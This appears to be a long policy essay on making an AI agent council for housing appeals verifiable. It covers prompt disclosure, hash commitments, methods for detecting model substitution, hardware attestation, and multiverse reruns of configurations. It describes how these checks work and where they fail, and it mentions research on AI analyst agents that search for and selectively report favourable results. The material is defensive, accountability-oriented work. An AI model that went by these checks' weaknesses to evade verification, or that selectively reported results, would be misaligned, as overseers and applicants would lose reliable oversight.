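Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for a housing authority to withhold its prompts, because it has no competitors. Its suppliers do have competitors, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the General Services Administration's June 2026 draft exempted trade secrets from some of its documentation duties. But Anthropic and xAI have published prompts for their main products, and xAI licensed others to reuse its prompts. If a supplier still insists on keeping the text it adds secret, the authority can require it to show that text to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

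Some researchers are developing ways to run such checks without either side revealing its secrets. MINT Lab describes a collaboration in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. It published the method but no score for the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In a 2024 demonstration with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, OpenMined used the small, old model GPT-2 and five rows of sample data in place of a frontier model and a confidential biosecurity test. These trials suggest the approach works on a small scale. An auditor who only has to read a council's prompts doesn't need this approach, but the authority needs to let someone other than the head choose the auditor, and to let the auditor announce that something is wrong without quoting the secret text.

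Privacy is the strongest reason to withhold part of the record. A rendered prompt contains the applicant's medical letters, and perhaps a neighbour's complaint. The applicant should normally receive the whole record except other people's private details, and the public should receive a version with everyone's private details removed. However, a head who decides what to black out could remove an unfavourable memo along with the private details.

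The hashes used to seal a configuration can limit this. The authority divides the record into parts $m_1$ to $m_n$ and joins a different random salt $r_j$ to each before hashing it. It then hashes all the results together:

$$h_j = H(r_j \,\|\, m_j), \qquad c = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_n)$$

The authority publishes *c* when the council decides. Later it releases the text and salt of each public part, but only the hash $h_j$ of each private one. Anyone can recompute *c* from these, see how many parts the authority withheld, and check that the others haven't changed since the decision. An auditor who receives a withheld part with its salt can confirm that it is the original and judge whether privacy required withholding it. As with a sealed configuration, the hashes don't prove that the agents received this text.

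On balance, a housing authority should publish the templates before any appeal arrives and give each applicant the rendered record with the decision. The auditor should see everything, including what the authority withholds from the applicant.

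## Checking that the published council is the one that ran

A published configuration binds the head of appeals only if somebody else can confirm that the council used it. An applicant who receives the full record of an appeal still has only the authority's word that the agents received the recorded prompts and that the named models cast the recorded votes. Grok's live prompt contained a line that its published files lacked, and Brainpool's published procedure didn't generate most of its curves.

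Two parties could make the council that runs differ from the published one. The head could slip a memo into one applicant's prompts, or a company that runs one of the models could save money by substituting a cheaper model. Most research concerns the company, but some of the methods would also detect tampering by the head.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can show | Whom the auditor must trust |
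|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model again | The model's weights and the full record | Whether this model, prompt and settings produced this text | Whoever kept the record |
| Compare many answers | A reference copy, or reference answers | Whether the service runs the claimed model | Whoever supplied the reference |
| Compare probabilities | A service that reveals them | Whether anything has changed since an earlier day | Whoever vouches for the starting point |
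| Check a mathematical proof | A supplier that produces proofs | Whether a committed model computed the answer | The authors of the proof software |
| Check a chip's signature | Suitable hardware and readable code | Which program ran | The chip maker, and whoever built the program |

### Running the models again

If the council uses open-weight models, an auditor can download the same ones, give them the recorded prompts and compare the results. But the text often differs even when the council did use those models. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions at temperature zero to several services that ran two small open models. The answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

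The root cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the varying order to changes in how many requests a server processes at once, and largely rejects the common explanation given earlier, that a chip's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch is larger. An agent's vote on an appeal can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

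The lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the lab rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were the same.

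The fix slows the server down. In a separate test by the lab, it increased the time for a workload from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output cut the speed of a whole batch of 11 by 56%, which may be why few commercial services offer repeatable output. A housing council doesn't need to answer in seconds, so an authority that runs its own models could accept the delay. It would also have to record the number and type of chips, which *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found can change answers. Reusing stored calculations from earlier requests can also change answers, as *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found by sending requests one at a time.

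These small errors matter most when an agent is undecided. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), they have a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that gives "refuse" a 99% probability will almost always refuse again, but an evenly split agent may change its answer. Reruns are therefore least conclusive on doubtful appeals, where the head's choices have the most influence.

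Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, get around this by checking each token instead of comparing finished texts. A model gives every possible next token *i* a score $\ell_i$. The software adds a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so an auditor with the same seed can reproduce them. The auditor feeds the supplier's text into a trusted copy of the model and, at each position, compares the supplier's token $t$ with the copy's own choice $\hat t$:

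$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_t$$

If the two tokens match, δ is zero. If they differ only because rounding changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens, δ is small, but a different model or setting tends to make it large. The copy always continues from the supplier's text, so one early difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. At temperature zero, the random term disappears and the auditor needs no seed.

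In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a quantised one, which stores its weights with fewer digits to save memory. One agent's written reasons on a single appeal might be that long. Smaller departures, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, can take thousands of tokens to detect.

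A hidden memo should show up in the same way, because it would have changed the agent's scores and the auditor's copy wouldn't have read it. This works only if the auditor gets the agents' original text from the supplier or a sealed log, not from the head of appeals.

### Comparing many answers

Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model such as Claude, but they can test whether a service's answers look like those of the model it claims to run. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that it rejects only if the data would otherwise be surprising. Here the assumption is that the service is honest. For every prompt *x*, the service should give each possible answer *y* with the same probability as the claimed model:

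$$H_0: \; P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{claimed}}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

Cai and colleagues used a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy. Let *k* measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. Let *a* and *a′* be two answers from the claimed model, and *b* and *b′* two from the service. The squared discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a, a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b, b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a, b)]$$

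where 𝔼 means the average. Suppose two answers from the claimed model match in 20 positions on average, two from the service match in 22, and one of each matches in 18. The result is 20 + 22 − 36 = 6. If both sources behaved identically, all three averages would be equal and the result would be zero.

Chance alone can produce a discrepancy above zero, so the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the discrepancy, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the published council is the one that ran.

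The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. For the smaller model that Cai and colleagues tested, its power to detect quantisation stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is also how often it wrongly flags an honest service. They also trained text classifiers to tell four models from their quantised versions, and these were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time. These tests can therefore detect a different model much more reliably than a compressed copy of the right one.

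Honest services also differ in ways they seldom document, such as default temperature, and a test with a strict null hypothesis flags all these differences as cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore widens the null hypothesis to cover a set of legitimate configurations. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for a temperature fitted to the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain very surprising.

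In 13 of 16 test settings, API-TAIL had at least a 69% chance of detecting a service that answered one request in ten with another model, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents in total. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. With the same wide definition of honesty, the discrepancy test detected none of this partial substitution in the settings where the two were compared. But API-TAIL also detected none in one of the 16 settings, and it requires the claimed model's weights.

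For closed models, an auditor can store reference answers instead. With 250 requests, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) clearly distinguished honest services from those that had completely substituted another model. This held for all 240 ordered pairs among 16 models, including pairs of Claude models. With this method, the auditor has to trust whoever supplied the reference answers.

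*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Llama models departed from the reference weights, so these checks have a practical use. But a passing test is evidence about the service in general and can't show which model decided a particular appeal.

Some hosted models hide their reasoning and show users only a summary. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose watermarking these summaries. A trusted auditor uses a secret key to assign each model its own set of favoured words, then trains a small add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often in its summaries. The auditor later counts those words to check whether a summary fits the claimed model.

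At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected substitution in 97.5% of cases on general questions and in nearly all cases on mathematics and code. The main tests used four open models with at most seven billion parameters, far smaller than most commercial models. The method also requires the supplier's cooperation, and it tests the summary rather than the answer. If a separate process writes the summary, even a perfect score doesn't show which model cast the vote.

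### Reading the model's probabilities

Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These log-probabilities contain much more information than the text. When an agent votes to refuse, the text is the same whether the model gave that vote a probability of 51% or 99%, but an auditor who sees the probabilities can tell the two cases apart.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send a service the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They average the log-probability of each token *i* over two periods and calculate how far the averages have moved across all *m* tokens:

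$$S = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| \bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)} \right|$$

A shuffle like the one in the discrepancy test then shows whether *S* is larger than expected by chance. The method can detect one further training step on a single example. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents, compared with $146 for the discrepancy test.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two of the companies they contacted said they couldn't share details, though one added that it regularly makes changes. The method can't distinguish a new model from new chips or an altered system prompt, so a suspected change is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model was replaced.

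The main weakness of this check is that many suppliers don't provide log-probabilities. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025 OpenAI returned them for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic returned none. An authority that wants this check should therefore require log-probabilities in its contract and start tracking on the day it commits to a configuration.

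### Proofs on a random sample

Some checks are too expensive to run on every appeal, but a random sample can reveal widespread departures. Suppose 5% of the council's decisions depart from the published configuration and the auditor checks 60 at random. By the private-trial formula, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

This assumes that each check always recognises a departure. If α is the share of decisions that depart from the configuration and *d* is the chance that a check recognises one, the probability of finding at least one in *n* checks is

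$$1 - (1 - \alpha d)^n$$

With α still at 5% and *d* at 50%, the same 60 checks succeed only 78% of the time, and the auditor needs 119 checks to reach 95% again. Once the decisions are final, the authority should draw the sample using a public random value, as it does for panels.

Sampling is unlikely to catch a single targeted change. If the head tampers with one appeal out of 1,000, a sample of 60 includes it only 6% of the time. Every refused applicant should therefore be able to ask for their own appeal to be checked.

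In verifiable computation, a supplier proves that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs, such as the model's weights. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a random sample of requests. The supplier first publishes a commitment to the model. When it answers a request, it records the scores behind each token and sends a commitment to those scores with the answer. An auditor who has posed as an ordinary customer then asks for proof of certain answers. The supplier recalculates those answers at full precision and proves how far the recorded scores were from the exact ones.

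Normal service slowed by only 0.3% to 1.0%, although each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. A check flagged a quantised model at least 1.3% of the time and a different model over 40% of the time, with an estimated false-alarm rate below one in 100,000. Even if *d*, the chance that a check catches a broken promise, is only 1%, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of exposing a supplier that breaks its promise on a tenth of requests. That is a small number of checks for a company with billions of requests, but a housing authority probably hears fewer appeals than that in a year.

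Guo and colleagues assume that the supplier cheats to save money, so their guarantee doesn't cover someone who would pay extra to change one decision. Their prototype also ran its proofs inside a protected area of an Intel processor, so the version they tested relied on Intel as well as on mathematics.

Purely mathematical proofs avoid that dependence but require more computing. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a supplier commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes in size and takes about 17 seconds to check. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Producing proofs took 72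 to 94 times as much computing per chip as running the model without them. A 40-page appeal file is many times longer than 1,024 tokens.

FlashProve's proofs also cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, which isn't how companies normally run models. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched that version's top choice at every position. The FlashProve team doesn't promise that its paper, formally verified protocol and working code all agree, so somebody has to compare them.

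*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adapts the approach to models as companies run them. The supplier commits to the weights, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens, and this commitment would also cover any text the supplier adds to the authority's prompts. The proof checks a random sample of the calculations. At the default setting, it guarantees only that less than half the computation and less than half the generated tokens break the rules. Lowering that limit to 10% makes a proof about 6.6 times as expensive. Even then, the proof may not cover the vote that decides the appeal, because a vote may be a single token.

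### Signatures from the chip

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how current Intel and NVIDIA hardware then produces an attestation, a signed measurement of the software it loaded. For a council, the process would go like this:

1. The authority publishes the source code of the program that assembles the prompts, runs the models and counts the votes.
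2. An independent engineer builds the program from that code and publishes its hash.
3. The chip measures the program it has loaded and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with the published hash.
5. A public log keeps each attestation, so people can check later what ran on a given day.

Cai and colleagues measured a 3% slowdown on a server handling 64 requests at once, and 15% when it handled only one. Attestation can cover the whole council, including the vote count, unlike a test of a single model. The measured program would also have to add the model's weights to the measurement and sign a hash of every prompt it sends, because the launch measurement alone doesn't show what the program later read.

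Attestation shifts the auditor's trust to the chip maker's keys and design. Whoever built the measured program matters just as much, because a chip will correctly attest a program that adds a memo to certain files. Somebody competent therefore has to read the code. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) adds that a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has already extracted the key from the chip, and researchers have documented physical attacks of this kind.

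### What is available in late 2026

Attestation is the strongest of these methods that customers can already buy, though suppliers sell it mainly to protect privacy. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) lists Phala, NEAR AI and Venice among the providers and reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference. Providers that use protected hardware carry at most 0.5% of the traffic on OpenRouter. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, offers a similar service. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish the full software that serves its models so that independent auditors can examine it. FlashProve remains an unmaintained research prototype, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

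A housing authority that can accept open-weight models can already run them at temperature zero, keep the full record, and pay an auditor to replay a random sample using Karvonen and colleagues' method. With closed models, it has to rely on statistical tests, its contract, and log-probabilities where the supplier returns them.

The authority's contract with each supplier could require the supplier to send the auditor a signed list of every call made through the authority's account, with hashes of the prompt and the answer. If the list contains a call missing from the published record, or a prompt with a different hash, the auditor can open that appeal first. Song, writing about dishonest suppliers, dismisses signed receipts because the company under suspicion would sign them. That objection has less force here because the authority needs to bind the head of appeals, and a company that sells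 access to a model has no stake in who gets on a housing list.

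## Auditing a whole council: a worked example

Shared control, advance rules, lotteries, published prompts and verification each bind the head of appeals on some choices but not others. To judge a whole council, an auditor has to apply them together and see what the head can still do to a known appeal. The audit below does this for the housing council. All its numbers are invented.

### From 144 configurations to one

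Suppose the caseworkers, the tenants' association and the auditor have agreed on what they would accept as reasonable:

- three pools of 20 agents each
- six prompt wordings, three of which ask whether the applicant has shown urgent need, while the other three ask whether the authority was right to refuse
- four voting rules (plurality, runoff, Borda count and pairwise comparison)
- two tie-breaks, one that keeps the original refusal and one that gives the applicant the best of the tied outcomes

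The acceptable set therefore has 3 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 144 configurations. At first the head can pick any of them with the applicant's file open, and nobody else will know. The authority then adds one constraint at a time.

| Constraint | Configurations open to the head | Who now makes the closed choice | Can others see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | The head makes every choice | No |
| The head and the tenants' association each strike one pool | 48 | Two opposed parties | Yes, they publish their strikes |
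| All parties sign and publish the voting rule and tie-break before applications arrive | 6 | The signatories, months earlier | Yes |
| A public random value picks the prompt wording, and the panel, after the file closes | 1 | Nobody, though somebody wrote the six wordings | Yes, anyone can repeat the draw |
| Applicants receive the full prompts | 1 | No further choice closed | An added memo would now show |
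| An auditor checks what ran | 1 | No further choice closed | A substituted configuration would now show |

The last two constraints don't lower the count, but without them it covers only the configurations the head can put on record. A head who can seal one configuration and run another can still choose from all 144, as well as configurations that no observer would have accepted.

The count also assumes that the sealed file fixes every other choice. If a clerk can decide whether the agents see the doctor's letter, every number in the table doubles, and the last three rows leave two configurations instead of one.

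### The same constraints in the wrong order

A lottery does not stop the head from controlling the selection if the head can still edit the pool's numbered list after the random value appears. Repeating the computation with the edited list will not expose the change, because it will still produce the published result.

A commitment made after private trials is no better. The head can run all 144 configurations on an applicant's file, find one that refuses, and persuade the signatories to seal it. The head then has one configuration left, as in the table, but has already chosen it from the 144.

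Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, discusses the same trick in research. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as a check on one another. Vaccaro's registration form therefore asks how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, and whether the results shaped their plan. Researchers can lie on the form, as Vaccaro admits, so sealing the council's configuration before the application arrives is safer.

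### Why the count misleads

Counting configurations treats every choice as equally powerful. Suppose the auditor instead runs all 144 configurations on 200 closed appeals, then checks what the head could still do depending on which choices the authority closes.

| Choices closed | Configurations left | Share of appeals granted | Appeals whose result the head could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
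| None | 144 | 22% to 61% | 90 of 200 |
| Pool, voting rule and tie-break | 6 | 26% to 57% | 74 of 200 |
| Prompt wording only | 24 | 38% to 45% | 19 of 200 |

Closing three of the four choices eliminates 96% of the configurations but protects only 16 of the 90 vulnerable appeals. Closing only the prompt wording protects 71, even though it leaves four times as many configurations. An authority should therefore report the range of outcomes the head can still reach, preferably for each appeal.

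Real analyses can be just as lopsided. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. That choice explained 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates.

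The prompt won't always be the most important choice. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried 960 ways of labelling German politicians' statements and analysing the labels, and found that the labelling algorithm mattered more than most other choices.

### Running every acceptable configuration

In the fully bound council, the head can't steer an appeal, but the outcome can still depend on chance. Even if nobody cheats, an applicant may lose because the draw picked a wording that puts the burden of proof on applicants.

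A multiverse rerun would reveal the problem. Once the council has decided, the auditor runs every acceptable configuration on the same file and publishes the share that agree with the decision. If Φ is the acceptable set, *d*(φ) the decision that configuration φ gives and *d*\* the official one, the agreement is

$$A = \frac{\left|\{\phi \in \Phi : d(\phi) = d^*\}\right|}{|\Phi|}$$

The method comes from psychology, where Steegen et al. (2016) introduced it in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They applied it to a published claim that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single. They listed reasonable ways to prepare the data, taken where possible from the original researchers' other papers, dropped inconsistent combinations, and ran the same test on the rest. The first study had reported a significant effect, but only 7 of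 the 120 versions of its data gave one. Preregistration would have stopped the researchers from choosing a version after seeing the data, but it wouldn't have revealed that the other 113 gave no significant effect.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) presents a closely related method that graphs the results of all reasonable analyses. The method includes only analyses that are justified, statistically valid and not redundant, and a council's acceptable set needs similar conditions.

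The rerun takes little computation if the council's agents rank all three outcomes without first talking to one another. The auditor needs only 18 runs, one for each pair of pool and wording, because a program can apply all eight combinations of voting rule and tie-break to the same ballots. With five agents, that makes 90 rankings per appeal, or 270 if the auditor does each run three times to allow for chance.

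The published results should include the runs that failed. In the rerun by Linde and colleagues, some language models returned no usable label for many statements, and these failures were more common for some political parties than for others. Dropping the failures without reporting them could have biased the comparison.

### An appeal at 96% and one at 55%

Suppose the council refuses an appeal, and 138 of the 144 configurations (96%) also lead to a refusal. The other six, which all combine the third pool with the Borda count, lead to the appeal being sent back. The authority can issue the refusal, because almost any acceptable configuration would have led to it. It should still tell the applicant about the six exceptions and leave the usual right of appeal open.

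Even full agreement wouldn't prove the refusal correct. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), one Mistral model labelled too few texts as opposing abortion under every prompt. The share ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% depending on the prompt, compared with 67.5% in the reference labels.

Now suppose the council had sent that same appeal back, as only 4% of the acceptable configurations would. This can happen honestly, because a configuration picked at random would land in the minority about four times in 100 appeals split like this one. A much higher rate needs an explanation.

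*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) introduces a comparable measure for research findings, the m-value. It is the probability that an analysis without major errors would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If researchers reported typical analyses, about 5% of their findings would have an m-value below 0.05. In a set of human analyses of immigration and support for welfare, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, as did 40% of the statistically significant ones.

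In the harder case, the council refuses an appeal with only 79 of the 144 configurations (55%) in agreement, while 47 grant it and 18 send it back. The auditor sorts the results by prompt wording and finds that the refusals come from 68 of the 72 configurations that put the burden of proof on the applicant and 11 of the 72 that put it on the authority. So the appeal depends on who bears the burden of proof, a legal question that nobody has answered.

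The authority shouldn't issue the refusal based only on the council's output. A human officer should decide the appeal and give reasons, and the applicant should be told how the configurations split. The authority should also get a ruling on who bears the burden, and apply it to later applications. If the ruling puts the burden on applicants, the other three wordings leave the acceptable set, and agreement on a similar appeal would rise to 94%. The authority mustn't drop those wordings for the present appeal after seeing the results, because it could then pick whichever set gives the answer it wants.

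Steegen et al. similarly advise reserving judgment on findings that hold in about half the versions, unless there are strong arguments for particular choices, and fixing the source of the ambiguity. In their example, much of the variation came from a survey answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", that could count as single or as committed. They suggest wording it more precisely in future.

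The authority also needs a cut-off, say 90%, below which appeals go to a human officer. Steegen et al. don't offer one. The authority has to fix it in advance, or the head can decide which splits are too close after seeing who applied.

### What reruns of AI pipelines have found

Researchers have applied this approach to language-model pipelines since at least 2025, when Baumann and colleagues compared models and prompts for labelling texts. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI analysts test three hypotheses in nearly 5,000 runs. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical persona and one encouraged to look for support. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had only a modest effect.

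Miao and colleagues, however, found that a stated belief alone could produce opposing conclusions. Each of their agents tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and picked one to report. Agents with opposed beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they searched, and diverged further when they chose what to report. The long search may explain why belief mattered more here than in the study by Bertran and colleagues. A head of appeals who can run trials in private has the same opportunity to search through many results and choose which to report.

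AI reviewers found no major error in 86% of the reports that Miao and colleagues collected, so reading only the finished work is unlikely to expose such a search. Running 4,392 alternative analyses of the immigration question cost only about $100, and 71% of them gave a negative effect.

Gao and Xiao reran ten published papers at a median cost of $56 per paper. Depending on the paper, between zero and 78% of the valid analyses kept both the direction and the statistical significance of its result. In five papers, the data didn't support an assurance in the text about a particular choice or check. An authority therefore shouldn't accept the head's own robustness checks in place of a full rerun.

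A high share of supporting analyses can also mislead. In one of the ten papers, 91 of 192 analyses supported the published result, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the supposed cause had happened. As with the labelling experiment, the procedure in these studies applies to a council but the percentages don't.

### Who defines the acceptable set

The authority could go further and let all 144 configurations vote. Vaccaro suggests something like this for experiments, where researchers would register a set of versions and a rule for combining them. The head would then gain nothing by picking a single configuration, but the power to decide close appeals would pass to whoever defines the set.

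That person can change the published agreement without changing the council. In the 55% appeal, suppose all 24 configurations that use one of the wordings refuse. Adding six near-copies of that wording raises the agreement to 77%, and adding 22 raises it above the 90% cut-off. Adding silly configurations lowers the agreement, which makes sound decisions look doubtful and sends more appeals to human officers, whom the head may supervise.

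Omitted options are harder to notice. When Gao and Xiao had a model from a second company repeat their work, that model never proposed one of the statistical controls for one paper, and that paper's share rose from 10% to 46%. The two models agreed on the validity of only 66% of the options both had listed.

Several precautions help. Linde and colleagues group options together if they are equally good ways of doing the same thing, but not if one is clearly better, a distinction they take from Del Giudice and Gangestad's *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021). They also want independent experts to check the set of options before anyone runs it. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes collecting options from many people, because a single author can selectively add or omit them. Gao and Xiao divide the work among agents, so that one lists the options, another rates them before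 any results exist, a third runs them and a fourth checks the code.

For the housing council, the authority and the tenants' association could both nominate options. An independent housing lawyer could reject the unreasonable ones, though somebody would still have to choose the lawyer. The auditor could count near-copies as one option. They would all have to finish before the first application arrives.

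### Every constraint has its own designer

An objector can accept all of this and still deny that it binds anybody. Two parties struck entries from the three pools, but somebody wrote the pools and chose those parties. Somebody also listed the voting rules, wrote the six prompts, named the source of randomness and hired the auditor. A rule for making any of those choices would need an author as well, so the chain of authors either never ends or ends with a person whom nothing binds.

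On this view the safeguards may even do harm. An applicant can question an official who signs a refusal much more easily than a refusal produced by a strike, a sealed file, a lottery and a hash, even if somebody arranged that result at a step everyone has forgotten. Each new safeguard makes such a result look more respectable. The Brainpool curves came from a careful public procedure, but its designers could still have steered the outcome.

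The objector is right that somebody always remains unbound, but discretion may weaken when it passes to someone else. How the new holder holds it determines whether they can change the result of a known case, which is what matters.

A designer has less power to steer a particular case when the prompts are written in advance and apply to many cases. Whoever wrote the six prompts two years ago didn't have this applicant's file. If the prompts govern 1,000 appeals a year, an author who wants one person refused must also accept what the wording does to the other 999, and a sharp drop in the grant rate would be hard to miss. When opposed parties control a design choice together, neither can misuse it unless the other betrays its own side. If the choice is visible, outsiders can object before it affects anyone, and rerun the council with their own list of options.

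An appeal to a court or tribunal matters most when the other protections fail, because it lets people who had no part in designing the council overturn both the decision and the rule behind it. In practice, the chain of checks ends there. Judges and legislators also have discretion, but the public already relies on them to check officials, and the council doesn't add to their power.

This reply does not cover a supplier who breaks ties in closed code after reading the votes. Such a supplier acts late, on a single case, alone, unseen and beyond appeal. Giving the supplier the tie-break is worse than leaving it with the head, whom the applicant can at least identify. The reply is also weaker against bad policy than against the targeting of individuals. Writing the prompt early and in general terms does not protect a whole category of applicants, such as people without a fixed address. They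 need a party that represents them when the prompt is drafted, or a tribunal willing to strike the prompt down.

### Signs that the designer is not bound

An outsider who can't do a full audit can still look for warning signs. Some have innocent explanations, so each is a reason to ask questions rather than proof of steering.

- The date on the sealed file is later than the date the authority received the application.
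- The head can rerun, withdraw or reassign an appeal without recording a reason.
- The list of available agents changed between an appeal's registration and its draw.
- The published configuration doesn't cover ties, unusable votes or retired models.
- The authority keeps no log of rejected drafts, or the log for a polished prompt shows only one.
- Applicants can read the prompt template but not the full text that the agents received.
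- The person who proposes the configuration also defines the acceptable set or picks the auditor.
- The authority advertises the number of its safeguards, or an average agreement, but won't publish the split on each appeal.
- The council's decisions fall in the minority of acceptable configurations more often than chance would explain, and mostly favour the same side.
- Nobody outside the authority has ever reproduced a decision.
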